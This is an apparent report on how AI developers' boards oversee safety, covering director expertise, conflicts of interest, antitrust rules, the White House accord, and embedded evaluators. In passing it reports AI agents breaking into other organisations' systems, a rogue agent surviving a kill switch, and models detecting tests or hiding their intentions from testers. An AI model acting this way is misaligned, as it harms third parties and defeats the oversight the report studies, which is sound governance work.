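| Security and defence | Nakasone* | None | Fontaine |
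| Medicine and health | None | Narasimhan | Shah |
| Other natural science | None | None | Stubbs |
| Finance and economics | None | Liddell | Bernanke |
| Law | Seligman* | None | None |
| Technology business | D'Angelo* | None | None |

The directors' expertise is narrower than it looks in the table. Narasimhan's medical training and years in vaccine development may help him judge whether a model gives dangerous help with biology, which Kolter and Christiano are less able to do. But he has been a chief executive since 2018 and may be out of practice. Nakasone understands how states attack computer networks, but that doesn't mean he knows how an AI agent might escape from a test.

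### Is experience from other fields enough?

Experience of drug approval is relevant to overseeing AI. Before selling a new medicine, a company has to test it on people in stages, and it normally tells the regulator in advance which result will count as success. A company that ran five trials and reported only the one without side effects would be in serious trouble. A director who has spent years under these rules would be quick to ask an AI developer's managers what result they had promised to treat as a failure. Such a director has probably also seen expensive products abandoned late in testing, and so knows that a company can survive it.

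Experience in government and finance is also useful. A former official knows how regulators are likely to react to an accident and when to warn them. A former finance chief has spent years working with auditors who check whether a company's controls work in practice. That experience is relevant because much of the investigation after the Hugging Face breach concerned controls that OpenAI had but did not apply everywhere.

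A director's standing also matters, as Badolato and colleagues found for audit committees. The head of Novartis is unlikely to be intimidated by the head of Anthropic, but a young safety researcher might be. Anthropic also already employs many safety researchers, so its board arguably gains more from a director with experience that the company's staff lack.

Critics argue that a director needs technical knowledge to follow up on staff's answers. Mowshowitz writes that the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and the same description fits the board's safety committee. Narasimhan and Liddell can ask whether the model recognised that it was being tested, but if staff reply that they found no sign of it, neither man would know from his career whether they had looked in the right place.

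The comparison with medicines also fails for testing, which is the hardest part of overseeing AI. Regulators and drug companies have had decades to agree on what a good trial looks like, while AI developers still disagree about what to measure. Unlike a medicine, an AI model could also detect that it is being tested and behave better until the test ends.

HBOS, whose non-executive directors came almost entirely from outside banking, gives the critics some support. The German bank studies suggest that expertise helps most when a board has very little of it. By that reasoning, a first independent safety specialist would help Anthropic's committee more than a third would help OpenAI's. But this inference rests on only a handful of banks, and HBOS had no equivalent of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

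In 2026, AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. A machine-learning professor chaired OpenAI's safety committee at the time, while Anthropic's had nobody comparable. But there are only two companies to compare, and they had different models and disclosed different amounts, so nobody can attribute the size or number of the incidents to the people on the boards.

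Staff concerns may matter more to a committee without specialists, because its members are less likely to discover problems themselves. The day before Christiano published his statement, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that the company and its rivals were racing to build systems they might not be able to control. Narasimhan and Liddell would need to hear from people like him who still work at Anthropic, without executives choosing which employees the directors meet.

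Anthropic could also add safety expertise without losing either man's experience. The trust could give its vacant seat to a safety specialist, who would help choose directors and advise the board. But trustees don't vote on whether to release a model, so the committee would still have no member able to challenge a technical report. The trust would need to elect a specialist to the board to change that, and all four board seats it fills were taken when Narasimhan joined.

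### What the White House accord asks for

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on how companies should check their most advanced models. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

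The accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by the board. Each company is to "designate an independent committee of the board of directors", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The committee will receive reports from the staff who operate the controls and from the internal and external reviewers, and make sure the company fixes any problems they find.

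The clause requires independence but does not require any member to understand AI. A company without an AI expert does not have to explain why, while a company without a financial expert on its audit committee does. The clause also does not define independence, whereas the NYSE's rules set dollar limits and time periods. A company could comply by appointing three retired bankers or by renaming its audit committee.

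Regular reports would still help any board that hears as little about safety as Boeing's did before the 737 MAX crashes. But a committee without expertise might not notice what was missing from them.

In 2019, Meta, then called Facebook, settled a privacy case with the US Federal Trade Commission and had to create an independent privacy committee on its board. The members had to be able to understand privacy policies and compliance programmes. That standard is modest, but the AI accord sets no equivalent for safety.

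The signatories promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, and the accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Either the standards or a law could include an expertise requirement. The rules for audit committees also developed in stages. The US stock exchanges tightened their own requirements in 1999, and Congress added the disclosure rule on financial experts in 2002.

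## How do conflicts of interest shrink the pool of AI experts?

The White House accord calls for independent committees, but few people who understand frontier AI are independent of the companies that build it. People learn how these models fail mainly by working on them. Outside the developers, only their suppliers, some university researchers, and a few private and government testers have enough access to do that.

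Each way of gaining AI expertise creates a conflict of interest. An employee of one developer can hardly serve on a rival's board. A former employee may still hold shares in her old company that could rise in value if the rival she oversees delayed a release. Founders of start-ups that test AI models depend on developers as customers. University researchers may need a developer's grants or free computing credits to run experiments that their universities can't afford. Government evaluators see unreleased models in confidence and can't tell a competitor's board about them.

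Private evaluators make similar promises. In November 2026 Apollo Research, which tests AI models, agreed to place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the team can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. A member of that team would understand OpenAI's safeguards unusually well, but if she joined another developer's board, she would have to keep much of that knowledge confidential.

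Well-known experts also tend to have ties to several organisations. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, co-founded the AI security company Gray Swan and is a chief expert at the engineering company Bosch, according to his own page. OpenAI (2024) disclosed both roles when it appointed him. In September 2025 the chip designer Qualcomm (2025) announced that he had joined its board. The research funder Schmidt Sciences lists him in its programme on trustworthy AI (*Zico Kolter*).

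### Sharing a director with a competitor

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust law of 1914, forbids anyone to be a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time. Only people whom the board elects or chooses count as officers. The law therefore doesn't literally bar an ordinary researcher at one AI developer from joining a rival's board, though her employment contract probably would.

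The ban applies only if each corporation has capital, surplus and undivided profits above a threshold, which the FTC set at $54,402,000 for 2026. It also exempts companies that barely compete. Competitive sales are a company's revenue in its last financial year from products that compete with the other company's. Two companies may share a director if either one's competitive sales were below $5,440,200 or below 2% of its total sales, or if each company's were below 4% of its total sales.

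Suppose that a developer earns $30 billion a year, all from AI models, and one of its directors also sits on another board.

| The other company | Its competitive sales | Its total sales | Does section 8 bar her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival developer | $10 billion | $10 billion | Yes |
| A technology group with a small AI business | $5 billion | $300 billion | No, because 1.7% is below 2% |
| A laboratory that has raised $2 billion but sells nothing yet | None | None | No |

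The technology group competes for billions of dollars of the developer's business, and the laboratory may be doing the research most similar to the developer's. Either would gain from hearing what the developer's board discusses, but a board that checked only for compliance with section 8 would miss both conflicts.

Elon Musk raised the rule in his lawsuit against OpenAI. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025) summarises his complaint, which alleges that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Microsoft from March 2017 to March 2023. OpenAI was a nonprofit laboratory when the overlap began, but both companies were selling generative AI by the time it ended. A director can therefore become conflicted without taking on a new role. Section 8 gives directors a year to resolve the problem if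 a company's affairs change after they join.

Microsoft later had a non-voting seat at OpenAI, which Microsoft vice president Dee Templeton held from November 2023 until July 2024, according to Gizmodo's *Musk's Lawsuit Against OpenAI Gets a Boost From Lina Khan's FTC*. The defendants argued that Musk's claim was moot because both people had left. The Justice Department and the FTC took no position on the facts but disagreed with the defendants about the law. They said that a resignation alone does not end a claim, because a company could break the rule again and may still hold its competitor's secrets, and that enforcers don't have to prove that a shared director harmed competition.

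The agencies also argued that an observer without a vote can breach section 8, according to the law firm Cadwalader's *FTC & DOJ*. They made that argument in a lawsuit between other parties, and *Disconnecting Companies*, from the law firm BCLP, describes it as a late push to expand liability. But the FTC has kept enforcing section 8 since the change of administration. In September 2025 three people resigned from the board of Sevita Health because they also sat on the board of Beacon Specialized Living Services, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Announces Revised Thresholds for HSR Filings and Interlocking Directorates*. Kolter and Paul Christiano, the other safety researcher on OpenAI's committee, are both non-voting observers on the commercial company's board. If the agencies are right, either of them could still breach section 8 by joining a competitor's board.

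### What independence tests miss

Stock exchanges test whether a director depends on the company, so they can miss an interest in its rivals. A researcher with $1 million in Anthropic shares could pass the NYSE's fixed tests at another developer, even though she might gain when that developer did badly.

The tests are better at identifying directors with ties to suppliers. The NYSE does not treat a director as independent if she is an employee of a business that, in any of the past three years, paid the company or received from it more than $1 million or 2% of that business's revenue, whichever is greater. Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* explains that the company sells testing to AI developers, and a 2024 Gray Swan news item describes work for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Kolter would fail the test if he were a Gray Swan employee and OpenAI were listed on the NYSE and paid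 Gray Swan $1.5 million in a year. His own page lists him as Gray Swan's chief technical adviser, while the company's site lists him as its chief scientist. An outside adviser might pass the test, though he would have the same stake in the company's success as an employee.

The 2% rule is looser for large businesses. An employee of a company with $50 billion in revenue could pass even if the company traded $900 million a year with the developer.

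OpenAI was not listed when it appointed Kolter, so no exchange rule applied, and its announcement gave no figure for any payments to Gray Swan. Qualcomm is listed, and it reported in its filing that no transactions involving Kolter required disclosure (*Qualcomm appoints Dr. Jeremy Kolter to board of directors and governance committee*, 2025). But these filings cover only a company's own dealings with a director, so investors can't use Qualcomm's to learn about Kolter's ties to OpenAI's suppliers.

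Kolter's tie to Gray Swan could push his vote either way. A company that sells testing benefits when developers worry about jailbreaks, which would favour caution, but it also needs to keep those developers as customers. The conflict would be clearer if managers used Gray Swan's results to support a release, because he would then be judging his own company's work. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 among the models whose safety evaluations the company's research informed, so he may also owe confidentiality to OpenAI's closest rival.

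### Christiano under each rule

Christiano is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates advanced AI models. Section 8 does not exclude him, because CAISI is not a competing corporation. He was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust until 2024. If he were still a trustee, it would be less clear whether Section 8 excluded him. A trustee is neither a director nor an officer of Anthropic, but the trust elects most of Anthropic's board, and the agencies argue that the form of a relationship doesn't matter.

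Recusal (standing aside from a decision because of a conflict) affects him most at CAISI. According to a footnote to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, as a senior technical adviser he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. US law generally bars federal employees from working on matters that affect the finances of an organisation they serve as a director, so his recusal from OpenAI matters is probably compulsory. Recusing himself from evaluations of other companies' models also makes sense, because a bad result for a rival's model could help OpenAI.

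These recusals apply to his government work, and the announcement lists none for his work at OpenAI. He would have good reason to recuse himself there if the committee discussed whether to give CAISI early access to a model or dispute its findings. Even with recusals, he would still know what he has learned about other developers' models. The existing recusals have also taken one of the government's most experienced evaluators off the work he knows best, so CAISI has lost some of the expertise that OpenAI gained.

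Some ties trigger no rule. When Christiano posted *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether he had signed a promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2021. Another reader said that OpenAI's standard exit agreement also included a secret, lifelong promise not to interfere with its relationships with staff, suppliers and investors, and that OpenAI could wipe out the value of a former employee's shares if he publicly admitted to having made the agreement. Christiano, who said he had not addressed the matter publicly before, confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement but disagreed with the legal and practical analysis that the reader relied on. He said he had no OpenAI shares when he joined the government and has none now. The reader did not ask about shares in other developers, which could matter as much in a vote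 on delaying a release.

| Tie | Rule | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Advises CAISI | Government conflict rules | Recusal in his government work |
| Founded the Alignment Research Center | Section 8 doesn't apply to a research nonprofit that sells no competing models | Disclosure, and recusal if OpenAI hired it |
| Anthropic trustee until 2024 | Section 8 covers only roles held at the same time | Disclosure |
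| OpenAI employee until 2021 | The NYSE test looks back three years | Disclosure |
| Signed OpenAI's exit agreement | None of these | Disclosure |
| A seat on a rival's board, if he took one | Section 8 | Exclusion from one of the two boards |

"Disclosure" in the table means what a careful company would publish, since none of the three rules would force a privately held developer to publish it. The exit agreement shows why a developer should publish it anyway. Such a promise could make a director hesitate to explain a resignation to the public, though it would not stop him from opposing managers in a meeting.

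### How much expertise the remedies give up

Divestment, or selling the shares that cause a conflict, loses the least knowledge. Dan Hendrycks, another co-founder of Gray Swan, chose to give up his stake in 2024. The expert bears the financial cost, since they may have to sell before the company's value rises, or may find no buyer if it is privately held. Friendships and confidentiality duties also remain after the sale.

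Cooling-off periods do more harm in a fast-moving field because experts' knowledge goes out of date sooner. Under a three-year wait, the most recent leavers eligible now would have left a developer in late 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's most advanced model and nobody had to worry about AI agents breaking into another company over a weekend. An expert can keep up while waiting, as Christiano did. He left OpenAI before it released ChatGPT, then worked with newer models at his research centre and in government. But the jobs that keep an expert's knowledge current can create new conflicts of interest, as his did.

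Academics know less about how developers work internally and may never have tested the largest models, though a board seat would give them access to both. Being an academic doesn't guarantee independence either, since Kolter is a professor. Universities could publish their researchers' ties to developers. Developers could also contribute computing credits to a shared fund and let someone else decide who receives them, so that no professor would depend on the company she oversees to run her experiments.

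Retired researchers no longer need the next job or contract, so they are freer to take unpopular positions. But there are few of them because the field is young. Many probably kept shares in their former employers, and their technical knowledge goes out of date faster than a retired banker's.

Recruiting from other dangerous industries gives up the most knowledge of AI but avoids most of the conflicts. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years before resigning, has urged the industry to rely on safety experts from fields such as nuclear engineering and aviation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. He argues that AI developers have far less redundancy (backup protections that work when another fails) than those industries. His examples include a "kill switch" that failed to stop a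 rogue AI agent. An aircraft engineer would have asked what was supposed to happen if the switch didn't work. But she couldn't judge whether a model was hiding its intentions from its testers, so she would add most to a committee that already had an AI specialist.

A committee that wants two members who can challenge managers on safety may do best with a researcher who has left an AI developer and sold her shares, and an academic whose ties are to other organizations. Both will have conflicts, but they will rarely have to recuse themselves from the same decision.

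### Is some conflict worth accepting?

The argument for accepting some conflicts is that the ties usually come from the same work as the knowledge. A company that accepted only directors with no ties would tend to end up with the people who know least. Losing that knowledge would matter at OpenAI, which has committed to two state attorneys general to put safety decisions ahead of financial considerations, as Fortune (2025) reports. Its committee can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds, according to the California agreement quoted in the LessWrong discussion. A member who understands the evidence but occasionally has to recuse themselves could be more useful there than one who is always present but can't follow it. One LessWrong commenter also thought it reasonable for some thoughtful people to give up their public voice to join powerful institutions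 while others stay independent.

Critics reply that a conflict can change what experts are willing to say, which recusal doesn't prevent. Another commenter who had been affiliated with OpenAI wrote that the affiliation had led safety researchers, himself included, "to behave in low-integrity ways". He believes that AI companies have largely captured the field of AI safety, and he resigned his membership of Constellation, a group where he considers Christiano the biggest influence on strategy. On this view, the harm extends beyond one committee, because other researchers may follow a respected colleague's example.

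Christiano's statement is weak evidence either way. One reader thought he had softened its tone because he was now a director, while another found it starker than his earlier writing. He included OpenAI in his warning about the industry, which a captured expert would be unlikely to do on his first day. The harder test will come when he disagrees with a particular decision and has to choose between keeping confidentiality and disagreeing publicly.

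The critics are most persuasive about ties that affect every important vote, such as shares in the developer or a rival. Exchange rules are lenient about these ties. The stock that Anthropic will pay its independent directors doesn't count against their independence, while a safety researcher who earned $130,000 a year advising a company would fail the NYSE's independence test at that company. For narrower ties, a board could count how many of last year's safety decisions the candidate would have had to sit out. If she would have missed only one or two out of twenty, her knowledge is probably worth the inconvenience. She would be more useful as an adviser if she had to sit out most of the release decisions. Outsiders could judge this tradeoff only if the company published each member's ties, the decisions they sat out, and who judged the evidence in their place.

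## Can advisers or training take the place of an expert director?

An AI safety researcher with too many conflicts of interest to vote on a developer's releases could still advise the directors who vote. A board could also keep its present members and teach them about AI. Both avoid some of the difficulty of recruiting expert directors from a small pool, but an adviser has no vote and a short course can't produce a specialist.

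### What makes an adviser useful

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets a company's audit committee hire lawyers and other expert advisers without asking managers, and the company has to pay them. The committee also appoints and oversees the outside auditor, who reports to it directly. No general US law gives a committee that oversees AI safety the same power to hire advisers, though a board can write it into the committee's charter.

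If managers choose the adviser, set the questions and comment on the first draft, the directors are in effect reading another report from managers. An adviser hired by the committee can meet the directors alone and tell them which questions managers didn't want asked.

An adviser's access to information matters as much as who hires the adviser. In the Emerging Communications case, the investment bank worked for the directors but approved an unfair price because the buyer had withheld his latest projections from both the bank and the directors.

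Gesser and colleagues explain that Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on outside experts, as well as on the company's staff, if the company chose the experts with reasonable care. This encourages boards to seek advice, but a board that mainly wanted legal protection might prefer an adviser who raised few doubts.

### Review boards for mining waste

Mining companies use dams to hold tailings, the wet waste left after extracting metal from ore. In January 2019, one of these dams collapsed at Brumadinho, Brazil, killing about 270 people. The mining industry's main association, the UN Environment Programme and a group of investors responded with the *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management* (2020), a voluntary code. The code requires companies to appoint an independent tailings review board for sites where a failure would do the most damage. The board's senior engineers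 review the dam's design, construction, operation and monitoring throughout its life, and certify in writing that they follow best practice in avoiding conflicts of interest.

The review board reports to an "accountable executive" rather than to the company's directors. This executive answers to the chief executive but must communicate regularly with the directors, and either side can start the conversation. The directors also receive the results of periodic reviews of how the company manages its tailings, but they may hear the engineers' doubts about a particular dam only from the executive responsible for it. Companies must publish summaries of the main findings from other safety reviews, but the standard's list of required disclosures doesn't name the review board's reports.

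One of the standard's rules would suit AI developers well. A contractor that carries out a dam's periodic safety review can't carry out the next one, so it has no repeat contract to protect or earlier conclusion to defend. The limit doesn't apply to the review board, which advises continuously, so its members can get to know the site.

*Leveraging Knowledge and Experience of a Well-Formed Independent Tailings Review Board* (Gerritsen, Johndrow and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers from mining and consulting companies have used review boards for more than 30 years. The number of failures the boards have prevented is much harder to determine. Members of the industry association promised to meet the standard at their most dangerous sites by August 2023, and dam failures are too rare for a few years of results to show much. A mining handbook from SME, a professional society, describes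 the institute that will verify compliance as still being set up.

### BP after Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked BP to appoint an expert director but accepted an alternative. On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. According to the agency's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, a committee of BP's directors monitored safety, but no director had a background in refinery operations or process safety (preventing fires, explosions and leaks). In 2007 the agency recommended that BP appoint one.

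A panel chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker recommended that BP's board hire an independent monitor for at least five years to report annually on the company's progress, according to Chemical Processing. BP chose L. Duane Wilson, one of the panel's 11 members, NS Energy reports. Wilson already knew the refineries' weaknesses and what the panel wanted BP to do about them.

The Chemical Safety Board closed its recommendation in 2016 as an "acceptable alternative action". By then BP had added several directors with relevant backgrounds, and an independent refinery expert was advising the board's safety committee, which regularly reviewed safety measurements. BP ended up with both, so the case doesn't show that an adviser can replace an expert director.

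The results were mixed. In October 2009, more than two years after Wilson's appointment, the US workplace safety regulator proposed $87 million in fines for hazards it said BP had not fixed at Texas City. Wilson could report slow repairs to the directors but couldn't order BP to speed them up.

The following April, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Wilson's assignment covered BP's five US refineries, so he had no reason to examine its drilling. A director with his knowledge would have been responsible for overseeing the whole company and might have asked whether the drilling business had the same problems as the refineries.

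After the spill, BP's board hired another independent expert, Carl Sandlin, to check that the company carried out the recommendations of its internal investigation. BP's plea agreement with the US government also required a process safety monitor, whom the company mentions in its report to the Environmental Protection Agency for 2015 (BP (2016)). BP could end an adviser's contract after a critical report, but it couldn't simply dismiss a monitor required by a criminal settlement.

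An adviser's influence may also fade. In September 2022 a fire killed two workers at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, one of the five that Wilson had monitored. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) notes that the board's report on the fire called Texas City an accident that everyone in the chemical industry should know about. The fire came fifteen years after Wilson's appointment, so it is weak evidence against his work, but it suggests that a company needs to keep checking even after it has learned a lesson.

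### Nuclear safety review boards

Nuclear operators use review boards too, and often fill them with retired industry executives. Joel Gebbie, a former chief nuclear officer, has helped utilities with offsite safety review boards and with mentoring senior executives, according to the US nuclear company Holtec International. Such advisers are hard for managers to mislead, but they come from a small professional community and may find it awkward to criticise executives they know.

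Nawah Energy Company's *Oversight Committees* describes an arrangement that suits directors better than the mining standard does. Nawah operates the United Arab Emirates' nuclear plant, and a Nuclear Safety Review Board independently assesses its performance. A separate committee of six people with long international experience in nuclear energy reports directly to the board of directors. It meets at least four times a year, inspects facilities, speaks directly to staff, and can decide matters that the directors delegate to it.

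An AI developer could copy this committee almost exactly. Its members would not all need to qualify as directors, and the company could choose a biologist, a security specialist and an alignment researcher to cover different dangers. But there is no good measure of how much safety such committees add. Nuclear accidents are rare, and regulators also inspect the plants, so a plant's good safety record could have causes other than its committee.

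### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give independent evaluators access to Anthropic similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face breach, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company operates, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and evaluators can't test that from outside.

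Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun work under these terms. Six METR employees have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators work under tighter terms, such as SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's risk report and needs approval to publish.

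OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators with narrower assignments in November. METR is studying how models misbehaved in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research is investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

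UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo can interview, though Apollo can suggest names. Mowshowitz argues that these terms fall well short of what Altman promised, and that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The directors need a source other than managers on that question more than on any other.

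So far these evaluators do not look much like advisers to the board, because the companies choose them and negotiate what they can see, and many of their findings go to the public. In October, CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that questions about their funding, access and reporting lines remained unanswered. Under the White House accord, a board committee should at least receive the evaluators' reports. The accord is voluntary, so each company can decide whether the committee also chooses the evaluators and settles disputes over access.

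Evaluators' funding varies too. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't have to rely on fees from developers. Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but a partner that benefits from a developer's success has a reason to assess it leniently.

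Evaluators also depend on staff being willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. A board committee could reduce this fear by hearing from staff directly and requiring managers to get its approval before disciplining anyone over contact with evaluators.

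Outside evaluators can do testing that no part-time director could, however expert, and there is some evidence that they find things companies miss. METR's *Updates* records that a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March also found new weaknesses.

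Evaluators can also share scarce expertise among competing companies. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, while antitrust law would stop one person from sitting on both boards. But if METR's methods have a blind spot, both companies share it.

A board could make the evaluators its own advisers without much new law. Its safety committee would approve the evaluators and the scope of their work, read their unredacted reports, and meet them without managers present. Audit committees already have this relationship with auditors.

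### What training can teach

Few boards had a plan to train directors in AI by early 2026. A National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) report cited by Axios found that 17% of boards had an AI education plan for directors and 6% had a committee dedicated to AI. In a McKinsey survey also cited by Axios, 66% of directors said their boards had limited or no knowledge of AI. The NACD and other groups now offer courses and certificates in overseeing AI.

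Training appeals to boards partly because they are struggling to recruit. Only 6% of new directors at Fortune 500 companies in 2025 were current or former chief technology, information or data officers, according to a report by the recruiters Heidrick & Struggles cited in Corporate Board Member's *Boards May Need To ‘Build’ Their Own AI-Literate Candidates*. The magazine suggests requiring several directors to learn about AI and serve on a committee that deals with it. Training is less optional at financial companies in the EU, where every director must keep up with technology risk.

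A course lasting a few days could teach an AI developer's directors the parts of a safety report that any diligent person can follow, such as the arithmetic of clean test runs. It could not replace the years of running tests that teach a specialist to judge whether testers got the best performance out of a model.

There is little evidence that training changes directors' decisions. The surveys count education plans and record how much directors say they know, but they don't measure how well directors judge a proposal. One director in the cybersecurity interviews had long lessons from technology executives, but nobody measured whether the company became safer. Supervisors told Silicon Valley Bank to train its directors, and the bank failed within a year.

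Certificates can make a board's lack of expertise harder to see. One count of AI experts on the boards of large US companies accepted a certificate in AI as expertise, so a director could qualify after a short course.

Researchers could use invented board papers to test whether training helps directors spot flaws. Suppose that 300 directors each read two papers asking them to approve a release. One paper is sound, and the other has a hidden flaw, such as presenting ten tasks repeated five times as 50 separate results. A hundred directors get no training, and the others take one of two courses before reading the papers.

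| | Feel confident in their judgement | Reject the flawed paper | Reject the sound paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Course A | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| Course B | 55% | 60% | 20% |

Course A doubles directors' confidence but leaves them no better at telling the papers apart, because they now reject both more often. Course B raises confidence less but teaches them to recognise the flaw. A survey that asked directors how well prepared they felt would favour course A. Course A could do harm, since overconfidence is one explanation researchers give for why expert bank directors backed more risk.

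### The case against a designated expert

Many lawyers and commentators prefer training the whole board to recruiting one AI specialist. Gesser and colleagues made the best-known case for this in April 2026 on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. They argue that few people have both deep AI expertise and the qualifications to be a director of a listed company, that other directors may defer to the expert and debate less, and that appointing one may lead investors to ask why the board has no expert on cybersecurity, politics or the environment.

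The D&O Diary's *AI and Corporate Governance* (2026) raises the concern that adding specialists could leave too few directors who know how to run a business in the company's industry. Over the years, commentators have called for directors with expertise in accounting, cybersecurity, risk management, environmental and social issues, human resources, and geopolitics. A board of eleven with a separate specialist in each of these areas and in AI would have four seats left, one of them usually held by the chief executive.

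This arithmetic overstates the problem, because one director can cover several subjects. Companies in the study by Adams and colleagues credited their average director with about three skills. Gesser and colleagues also say the difficulties "should not dissuade companies" from adding AI expertise if they find a suitable candidate. Their argument is mainly about companies that use AI. At a company whose product is advanced AI, a specialist arguably brings the industry knowledge that Gesser and colleagues want to protect.

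Some of the objections to expert directors also apply to advisers, who come from the same small pool and often have the same conflicts of interest. Directors may defer to an outside expert even more than to a fellow director, since the law protects them when they rely on the expert and they rarely have to argue with her at the next meeting.

### Choosing and questioning an adviser

A board that relies on advisers still needs some knowledge of its own. Suppose a safety committee must choose between two evaluators. One offers to run standard tests on the finished model in two weeks. The other wants eight weeks, access to earlier versions and private interviews with staff. Managers recommend the first, which is cheaper and won't delay the release. A committee without a specialist may consider both respectable and pick the cheaper one. A specialist would know that the quicker tests couldn't detect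 a problem that arose during training.

An adviser answers the questions in her instructions, so when her report arrives, the directors have to notice any questions the instructions left out. In the cybersecurity interviews, one company's board got an independent review only because its expert director asked for it.

Boards can partly make up for a lack of expertise by asking for a second opinion or letting evaluators publish their reviews. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are public, so Anthropic's directors can read what other researchers think of METR's reasoning. This helps most when the directors have time, and much less with a confidential decision about next week's release.

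| | Recruiting an expert | Hiring an adviser | Training the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Deep in one or two subjects | Deep, and the board can hire for each subject | Basic |
| Speed | Months, and perhaps a wait for an empty seat | Weeks, once the adviser has access | Days |
| Independence | Often limited by shares or past employers | Depends on who chooses and pays | No change |
| Accountability | Owes legal duties to the company | Answers for a contract and a reputation | Same duties as before |
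| Vote | Yes | No | Yes |

On a committee of five, an expert's vote decides the outcome only when the other four members split evenly. But a director also has a right to the company's records, can put an objection in the minutes, and stays in the room when the discussion becomes uncomfortable. An adviser has these advantages only if the board grants them, and managers may object most strongly to her presence when the board most needs her.
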